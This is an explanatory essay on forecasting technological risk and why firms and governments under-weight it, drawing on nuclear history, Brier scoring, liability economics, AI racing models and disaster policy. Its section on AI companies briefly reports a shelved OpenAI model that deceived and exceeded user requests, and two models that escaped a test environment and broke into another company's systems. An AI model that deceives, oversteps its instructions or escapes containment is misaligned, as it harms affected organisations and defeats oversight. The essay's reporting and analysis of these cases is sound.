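# Forecasting the risks of transformative technology: why institutions under-weight them and whose forecasts to trust

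## What a forecast of technological risk is and how it is scored

Forecasting technological risk means estimating whether and when a new technology will arrive, what harm it may do, and what people could do to reduce that harm. Governments, companies and insurers use these estimates to decide what to fund, regulate or prepare for. The stakes are highest with transformative technology, which could change society as much as electricity or agriculture did. Forecasts come from specialists, markets, AI systems, scenario writers and generalists with good track records, and they often disagree.

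Nuclear energy supplies an early case. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of drawing power from the atom were "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that it set him pondering, and that as he crossed Southampton Row he saw how the thing might work: an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could, in a large enough mass, sustain a chain reaction. Adams (2013), in *Anniversary*, dates the idea to 12 September, the day after the speech, and the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942. (Szilard's own account, which his wife taped decades later, gives no exact day.)

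The leading specialist was wrong about the future of his own subject, but it is much less clear that a listener in 1933 could have known it. Szilard had never worked in nuclear physics, though he had read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells. He could not name an element that would work. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong, and the two London professors he approached were unenthusiastic. Nobody discovered fission, the process that makes a chain reaction possible, until December 1938. That same month, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction because he could not make it work.

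Deferring to eminent scientists would not have settled the matter either, because they disagreed. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces four decades of argument about atomic energy before 1939. The chemist Frederick Soddy was convinced that someone would harness it. Francis Aston, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory, said in 1922 that its release "may well be the greatest achievement of the human race". But doubters could point to thirty years of disappointment since newspapers promised, around 1903, that an ounce of radium would drive a car around the earth. Rutherford also had a sound technical argument against it, because the proton beams of 1933 took far more energy to run than the few successful collisions released.

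Rutherford may also have played down atomic energy on purpose, to delay a terrible new weapon. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, relays this argument from the historian John Jenkin. The evidence is mixed. In 1916 Rutherford said in public that he hoped nobody would release the energy until mankind had learned to live in peace. But in a private letter to an old friend, where he had less reason to pretend, he was just as dismissive as he was in public and added that he slept "quite soundly at nights".

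Like that 1933 listener, an adviser to a board or a minister often has several forecasts of the same danger and must decide how much weight to give each.

### What counts as a forecast

Strictly, a forecast is a probability or a range of values for a stated outcome by a stated date. Rutherford's remark was not one, and four surviving versions of it show why the definition matters, because they make different claims and only some of those claims were mistaken. In Badash and colleagues' version, he dismissed anyone who thought we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He was right about that. A footnote to Szilard's memoir quotes a biography in which Rutherford believed "we are not likely ever" to control the energy to any commercial value, which proved false within a generation. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report signed A. F.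 in the journal *Nature*, has "the merest moonshine" with no qualification. By 13 September, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) had told New Zealand readers that experiments had *proved* the hopes to be moonshine.

Words such as "not likely" also hide disagreements. Early in 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Once Fermi had given a number, the two men could see that they disagreed about how much risk to tolerate, which is a separate question from the physics.

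A forecasting question resolves when it is answered under rules fixed beforehand. "Will atomic power ever be practical?" can never resolve as "no" because it has no deadline. The question "Will anyone run a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction by 31 December 1942?" can resolve either way, provided the rules also specify who must confirm the reaction and what counts as self-sustaining.

Foresight is looser than forecasting. It is organised work on possible futures that prepares decisions and need not give probabilities. Military planning is the standard example. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that defence planners argue about how likely a contingency is but do not wait for agreement before they prepare for it. Language models drafted most of that report, which was written for the research organisation RAND,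 and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Foresight can be very useful, but without probabilities it cannot be scored.

### Capability, harm and the effect of a policy

People ask forecasters of a dangerous technology when a capability will arrive, what harm it will do, and what a given policy would change. A forecaster can be good at answering one of these questions and poor at the others.

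Sarma and colleagues distinguish the day a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the day it is in wide use and the day it measurably changes society. The gaps between these dates can be long or short. American factories saw the productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they began to adopt it, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Suppose a computer scientist expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, and an economist expects no major effect on jobs before 2045. Both may be right, because the first is forecasting when the capability will exist and the second when it will change society.

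Harm depends on what people do with a capability, and the inventors have no special insight into that. By early 1939 physicists everywhere knew about fission. Yet Badash and colleagues found that the applications seemed too distant to most nuclear physicists that year to explore carefully, and that if there was to be a weapon, "the next generation would do it". The first weapon was built within six years. The physicists understood the nucleus very well, but the timing depended on how much a government at war would spend.

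The effect of a policy is a further question, and people who agree on the science can still disagree about it. In March 1939 Szilard and Fermi agreed about the neutrons that uranium emits, because each had measured them. But they disagreed about whether secrecy would work, which their measurements could not settle. After a French team published similar results, Fermi thought that withholding their own papers had become pointless, while Szilard thought that continued silence would persuade the French to stop publishing too.

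A bare probability has the same limitation. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing some disaster has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that figure. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some other event or decision happens first, such as 20% if a licensing law passes and 30% if it does not. These are more useful, but the ten-point gap is not necessarily the effect of the law. Legislators are more likely to pass such a law when the danger has visibly grown, so an honest forecaster could give a higher probability of disaster if the law passes and still think that the law helps. Anyone who commissions conditional forecasts should ask the forecasters whether they have allowed for this.

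### The Brier score

Once questions have resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single event it is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. One who gave it 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster whose average is worse than 0.25 would have done better to profess complete ignorance. Some authors add up the squared gaps for the event and for its opposite, which doubles every figure, so it is worth checking which version a source uses before comparing two of them.

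The squaring is there to reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score. This deters forecasters who care about their score, but someone who cares more about headlines or funding has other incentives.

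A single score means little. If someone in September 1933 had given a 5% chance to a working chain reaction by the end of 1942, the forecast would have scored 0.9025, close to the worst possible. With a deadline of the end of 1941, the same 5% would have scored 0.0025, close to perfect. Neither score shows whether 5% was sensible, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty.

The base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened before. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, so about a fifth of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% occur. Calibration alone is not enough to judge a forecaster. If 20 of 100 questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who knows the base rate and answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.16. Another forecaster gives 80% to twenty of the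 questions, of which sixteen happen, and 5% to the other eighty, of which four happen. This second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has an average score of 0.07, and is far more useful to anyone who has to choose where to act.

### Why technological risk strains these tools

This works well for rain, where forecasts resolve daily and there are thousands of similar past days. New technology offers few past cases, and it is often unclear which of them are similar. Rutherford's letter contains a kind of base-rate argument: if dangerous atomic disintegration were feasible, it "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Another listener might have counted the promises of atomic power since 1900, found that none had come true, and reached the same conclusion. Both arguments use real evidence, but neither accounts for the discovery of the neutron in 1932, which had changed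 what physicists could try.

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the deadline passes, long after people have made the decisions that depended on it. Forecasters can be scored sooner on shorter-range questions, but Sarma and colleagues warn that a good record on these may not transfer. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass a named test by next year but poorly calibrated on when machines will match human intelligence in general. How far the skill carries over is an empirical question that short-range results alone cannot settle.

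Rare events cause a subtler problem. Suppose that a certain kind of accident has a 1% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 0% every year has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of a flawless record after twenty years. In a quiet year, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01. That difference is small, but the two forecasts might justify quite different budgets. If the true figure were 10% a year, twenty quiet years would have only a 12% chance of occurring, so they are decent evidence against 10% but almost none against 1%. Most of the catastrophes that worry governments have annual probabilities closer to 1%, so a good Brier score may show only that the disaster has not happened yet.

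Finally, forecasts change what people do. Szilard began thinking about a chain reaction because Rutherford had dismissed the idea. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A warning can instead prevent what it predicts. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 30% chance, another gives it 1%, and the government heeds the first and prevents it. The first forecaster scores 0.09 and the second 0.0001, so the one whose warning worked gets the worse score. A conditional question ("if the government does nothing") avoids this problem, but once the government acts, the condition fails and the question never resolves.

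### Four questions for every source

Scores alone will rarely settle whom to believe, so an adviser also has to ask what each source gains by its answer, what it has got right and on what kind of question, and whether anyone can check the claim.

In 1933 Rutherford's superb record was on the structure of the atom, not on what engineers would one day build, and if Jenkin is right, he also had a motive to discourage his audience. Szilard had no record in the field, and within months he had applied for a patent. The two differ most on the last question. Nobody could test Rutherford's "not likely ever", whereas Szilard wanted to go systematically through all ninety-two elements. He thought £2,000 would pay for the work, but could not raise it. The survey might well have found nothing, since Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and did not recognise the fission they had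 caused. But an adviser who could not judge between the two physicists could at least have seen that Szilard was proposing a test, and roughly what it would cost.

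## Why firms and developers give long-term risks too little weight

The company that builds a new technology usually knows more about its dangers than any outsider, but it also has the most to lose from an alarming forecast. When a company gives a risk too little weight, its leaders may not see the risk, may see it and keep quiet, or may describe it openly and carry on. Outsiders find these failures hard to tell apart, yet each needs a different remedy. Independent tests can inform leaders who do not see the risk, and a legal duty to disclose can make those who keep quiet reveal what they know. Neither will change much at a company that has already disclosed the danger and still finds it profitable to go ahead.

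### Damage the firm will never pay for

A firm can rationally continue risky work because other people suffer most of the harm. Liability law partly corrects this by making the firm compensate its victims, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court awards, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this changes behaviour.

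Suppose a project will earn $2bn and has a 1% chance of causing $500bn of damage. The expected harm is 0.01 × $500bn = $5bn, so society loses $3bn on average if the project goes ahead. But a firm with $50bn in assets can lose no more than $50bn. It expects to pay 0.01 × $50bn = $0.5bn in damages and gain $1.5bn overall, so it proceeds even if it has judged the risk correctly. Only a firm with more than $200bn to lose would turn the project down.

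The same limit weakens precautions. In Shavell's model a firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p(x)* falls as *x* rises, and an accident does damage *L*. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)L

but a firm with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, minimises

x + p(x)y

if it simply wants the highest expected profit. Suppose a safety programme costing $0.3bn would halve the risk in the example to 0.5%. It would reduce the expected harm by $2.5bn but save the firm only $0.25bn, so the firm will not buy it.

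That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. If the courts treat the $0.3bn programme as proper care, the firm will buy it to avoid the whole $0.5bn of expected payments. Shavell proves that, in general, defendants need fewer assets to have reason to take proper care under negligence than under strict liability. But the negligence rule does not stop the project, which still carries $2.5bn of expected harm, more than it earns, and the victims now bear all of that harm. Courts also have to know what proper care is, and perhaps nobody knows that for a new technology.

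Insurance does not solve the problem by itself. A fair premium for full cover would be $5bn, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the firm would never bear, so it has little reason to buy. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such requirements can improve firms' decisions but may also keep out poorer firms whose activities would be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions and less careful if it cannot. An insurer can easily check that a factory has sprinklers, but it is much harder to check how thoroughly a laboratory has tested an AI model.

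Some evidence suggests that firms respond to these incentives. Large companies had a reason to leave work with slow-acting hazards to small firms with few assets to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that the wish to escape liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

### Short horizons

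Delay weakens the incentive even for a firm rich enough to pay in full. Suppose the $500bn of damage would come in thirty years and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year. The firm would then value the damage at about $29bn today, and a 1% chance of it at about $0.29bn, so it would go ahead with the $2bn project however large its assets.

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives about how they handle earnings targets. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet a target. About 55% would delay a new project even if the firm lost a little value by doing so. And 78% would give up some long-term value to keep reported earnings smooth, although most of them would give up only a little.

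The executives were describing their own conduct and had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it was. None of the questions concerned catastrophes, but safety work resembles the spending they said they would cut, because its cost appears in this quarter's accounts and no accounts ever record the accidents it prevents.

Investors will wait a long time for profits, so impatience cannot be the whole explanation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and much of the return is years away. Investors will collect those profits themselves, but other people will bear much of any distant damage. In AI at least, the limit on liability probably matters more than short horizons.

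### Racing

Even a firm that planned decades ahead and would pay for all the harm it caused might cut corners if a rival would otherwise get there first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a simple model of this, in which *n* teams race to build AI. Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe success no better than a disaster.

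Suppose that every team knows every other team's ability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. To win, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up will therefore hold back as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e

and the leader will take exactly that much care, up to the maximum of 1. A narrow lead or a bitter rivalry means little safety. More rivals make it worse, because the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is μ/(n + 1).

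Now suppose that nobody knows anybody's ability, including their own. Each team then chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), again up to 1, which is higher than the average level when everyone knows everything. If μ and *e* are both 1, the results are:

| Teams | Safety if nobody knows any abilities | Average safety if everyone knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

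In this model, more information about who is ahead makes disaster more likely, because a team that knows how far behind it is also knows how much safety to give up to catch up. Every team in the model already understands the danger perfectly, so this result is not an argument against publishing what a team has learned about hazards. Even with that understanding, two teams that know each other's positions accept a 67% chance of disaster.

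The model assumes that safety always slows a team down, that the first to finish takes everything and that each team chooses only once. But developers can sometimes win by being careful, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that this happens often enough to matter. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Those companies, he writes, then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom. He has a stake in the argument, because it justifies Anthropic's decision to compete, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

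### How bad news gets lost

Leaders can also fail to see a risk that their own staff understand, partly because having a stake in an answer changes what people believe as well as what they say. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave participants the same file from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and rewarded them for accurately guessing the judge's award. Participants playing the plaintiff guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the defendant. The gap shrank to about $7,000 when participants learned their roles only after reading the file. They gained nothing by bluffing, so the roles must have affected how they read the evidence.

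Hierarchies add to the problem because managers who pass on bad news may get the blame for it. If managers at each of four levels pass on an alarming estimate 70% of the time, it reaches the board only 24% of the time (0.7^4).

Managers and engineers in the same organisation can estimate the same risk very differently. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people in the programme how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. He wrote in an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), that working engineers put the chance near 1 in 100 and managers near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

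The managers had a base rate available. Of about 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or roughly 1 in 25. A range safety officer at the launch site studied this record, allowed for better parts and closer inspection, and estimated a failure rate near 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 135 missions in all, and two ended in the loss of the shuttle. The chance of two or more losses was about 39% on the engineers' estimate and about one in a million on the managers'.

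Feynman could not tell whether the managers believed their own number. They may have wanted to reassure the government that paid for the programme, or they may have been sincere but out of touch with their engineers. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch never heard of this advice, so on that point at least they were ignorant rather than dishonest.

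### When the firm knew

Exxon's leaders had no such excuse about climate change. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the warming projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and journals, with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, they implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. Their average skill score was 72%, where 100% is a perfect match, while the projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

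In public the company took a very different line. Around 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation. ExxonMobil denies that it misled people, and its scientists did publish some of this work in journals. But Raymond's statements were a poor guide to the climate, while the internal reports were among the best available. A firm's research department can have a completely different forecasting record from its chief executive.

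### AI companies and their warnings

Leaders of AI companies often talk about the dangers of their products, and they have reasons both to exaggerate those dangers and to play them down. Claims that powerful AI is coming soon attract investment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei first called for a slowdown, in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A warning that AI may escape control also implies that the technology is extremely capable, and the warning may lead to rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

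Warning about risks also has drawbacks for firms. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that some lawmakers and White House advisers had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". A company that acts on its own warnings also loses time to its rivals.

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By early August Willison (2026) gave a count of 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, so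 signing required little sacrifice. The letter also had support from management. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a company statement in support. The letter is better evidence about racing, because its signatories cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory can step back alone, much as the model would predict.

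*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei went further on 30 November, proposing laws that would require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and the government could block training or release. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but companies that make small custom models cannot.

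Sacks's point about fixed costs is valid, since a $5m audit is trivial for a very large company but may put a start-up out of business. But its importance depends on whom the law covers, and Amodei calls his plan "frontier AI legislation", which suggests it is aimed at the most advanced models. Exempting small developers also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, and according to Shavell's analysis, the firms with the fewest assets have the weakest reasons to take care.

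A leaked draft bill allows a partial test of the charge. Anthropic had been circulating the bill among lawmakers before *Politico* published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than a rival bill already before Congress. Evaluators could certify themselves, officials would have to persuade a federal court before they could block a model, and the states would lose much of their power over advanced AI. If Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals, as Sacks alleged, it would presumably have asked for demanding rules in private. The draft instead looks like a company's attempt to protect itself from regulators.

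Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put older proposals into legal language, left out ideas too new to write down, and needed revised wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for. Amodei's November proposal was stronger than the draft, possibly because of a change of mind, the criticism or both.

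OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to explain if the company talks about danger only to advertise its products. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had planned an October launch and that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

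OpenAI probably sacrificed less than it seems by giving up the release. It had launched three other models that month, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Still, the company found a fault, gave up a release and admitted why, which a purely cynical reading does not explain.

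Anthropic has also accepted some delay. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company put off the initial training of its next model from November to January and will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. One would expect roughly this behavior from a company that believes its own warnings and fears its rivals.

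A company can also speak openly about danger in general while being reticent about its own failures. Curi reports that Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the following evening, a Friday. One official accused it of "hiding the ball". Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Both accounts may be true, because a company can control when outsiders learn of an incident by deciding when its own review is complete.

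### A checklist for a firm's forecast

- Would the firm have said this anyway? Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that a product is dangerous. If the firm would call it safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it is not, its reassurance lowers the 20% only to about 19%. If the firm would withdraw a dangerous product 30% of the time and a safe one 3% of the time, a withdrawal raises the 20% to about 71%. (These figures are invented, but rough guesses are enough to show which statements to ignore.) With AI companies it helps to ask which audience a warning serves, because one that irritates senators may please investors.

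- Do the internal documents match the public ones? Court cases, leaks and draft bills are the usual ways to find out. Staff opinion helps too. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. An adviser can also ask for measurements that a firm would rather keep to itself. Sarma and colleagues single out how much of a laboratory's AI research AI now does, and expect companies to be reluctant to share it for fear of rivals and regulators.

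- What has the firm committed, and who decides whether it has kept its word? Money, delayed releases and insurance count for more than signatures. A promise is weak if the firm judges its own compliance. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches a risk level that it calls "critical". In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought this might have crossed the threshold, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Altman did say that the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios, but outsiders could not tell whether the pledge had been triggered.

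- Who may publish without permission? Until 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned, and it dropped the terms only after journalists exposed them. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. Before relying on such evaluators, an adviser should ask whether they can publish a finding that the company dislikes, and who pays them.

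## Why politicians and officials act late on warnings

Governments can regulate firms that ignore distant damage, and they can prepare for disasters no firm would plan for. But politicians and officials also have incentives to wait.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters in the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched county results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings in the vote.

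The president's party gained votes in counties where disaster relief spending rose. An increase from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending brought no measurable gain. The estimated effect was slightly below zero, and even the top of its 95% interval was less than a sixth of the estimate for relief.

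The federal government also spent far more on relief than on preparedness, an average of $3.05bn a year against $195m from 1985 to 2004. In the run-up to the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 that had fallen to 5 cents, or 1 cent excluding grants to fire services that were mostly a response to terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the country was losing. When preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47bn a cycle, so an extra $6.7m of preparedness saved about $49m, or $7.37 for each dollar. Since a levee lasts longer than four years, they added the savings in later cycles, allowing for 4% interest and 6% wear a year. Over four years those rates compound to factors of 1.17 and 1.26, which gives

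7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

of avoided damage for each dollar spent. The margin of error on the 0.105% is wide, and it implies a range from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects. Governments presumably do the most urgent work first, so the next dollar would save less. Still, even $3 would be a good return.

Because the design only relates votes to spending, it cannot show what voters were thinking. Relief may also have gone to places that were already turning towards the president's party, and Healy and Malhotra only partly dealt with this problem by controlling for each county's previous vote. Voters can also have good reason to reward relief. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that a disaster can give sensible voters new information about the people in office.

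Voters' neglect of preparedness is harder to explain. Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored large projects as well as small ones, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term and it should have been clear who deserved credit. Relief early in a term won about as many votes as relief just before an election, so short memories don't explain the neglect. The only spending that clearly won votes was relief paid directly to individuals, as opposed to relief such as debris removal. But just 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the results don't show whether voters undervalue prevention or just prefer cheques. Voters may also never have heard of the projects, which the study could not test because it didn't measure news coverage.

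A shock can change what voters want, at least for a while. After the attacks of September 2001, the government spent heavily on airport security, which passengers could see. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern. The later question was stricter, but that can hardly explain the whole drop. Voters may be even less likely to demand protection from new technology, because they have no earlier disaster to remember.

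### Blame, credit and timing

Suppose ten officials each receive a sound warning of a disaster that has a 10% chance of happening, and each pays for measures that are certain to prevent it. On average, one official prevents a disaster and the other nine spend money on disasters that would not have happened anyway. Nobody can tell which official prevented a disaster, so all ten look wasteful. If all ten do nothing, on average nine look prudent and the tenth can say that the disaster was unlikely.

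Officials can lose their jobs for acting on a warning that turns out to be wrong. In February 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford backed a plan to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million Americans were vaccinated, and several hundred of them developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder. The pandemic never came. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control and had pressed for the programme, lost his job early in 1977.

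Sencer was not obviously wrong to worry. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the next health secretary. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticised officials for treating two decisions as one: whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it to everyone. If the government had made the vaccine but waited to use it until there were signs that the virus was spreading, the false alarm would have cost money but hurt nobody.

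Timing makes precautions even less attractive to officials. A disaster with a 2% chance each year has about an 8% chance of striking within a four-year term and a 45% chance within thirty years. An official who builds a flood barrier bears the cost immediately, but a successor, perhaps from another party, will probably be in office when the barrier is needed.

### Predictable surprises

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who taught at Harvard Business School, call the disasters that result "predictable surprises". Their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises* defines one as an event that surprises people even though they already had all the information they needed to anticipate it. They blame psychology, organisation and politics. People discount the future and prefer to leave things as they are. Departments hold separate pieces of the evidence, and nobody has the job of putting them together. A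 small group that gains from inaction lobbies harder than the many people who would each benefit a little from a remedy.

Their leading example is American airline security before September 2001. The airlines paid for passenger screening and the Federal Aviation Administration regulated it, so each could see the weaknesses as partly the other's problem. Government auditors had reported for years that screeners missed weapons. In the 1990s, a commission under Vice President Al Gore proposed tighter security, but the airlines lobbied against the more expensive measures.

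Bazerman and Watkins explain persuasively why known problems go unfixed, but they are less persuasive that leaders could have told this problem from all the others. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter found that American officials had plenty of signs of the Japanese attack, but that these were mixed in with many signs pointing elsewhere. A minister who hears warnings about pandemics, power cuts, bank runs and rogue software in the same month cannot put all of them first, so someone has to decide which ones deserve a closer look.

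### How to spot a neglected warner

Richard Clarke, who was the White House's counterterrorism chief in 2001, and R. P. Eddy tried to help with this in *Warnings* (2017). They studied seven disasters in which an expert had given a clear warning and the authorities had not acted, including Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. From these they drew a list of signs, which they call the Cassandra coefficient after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The signs fall into four groups:

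| What to examine | Signs of a warning that deserves more attention |
|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before; it sounds outlandish; a response is available |
| The decision-makers | Nobody clearly owns the problem; the subject is too complex for them; a remedy would offend their ideology |
| The warner | Has proven technical expertise; argues from data; is anxious, feels personally responsible and may be abrasive |
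| The critics | Have careers or money invested in the old view; lack expertise; say that now is not the time |

But Clarke and Eddy started from disasters that had happened, so the warner was right in all seven cases. Psychologists would expect such cases to look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each possible ending had been. Those who had been told an ending thought it had been more likely all along, and did not realise how much knowing it had influenced them.

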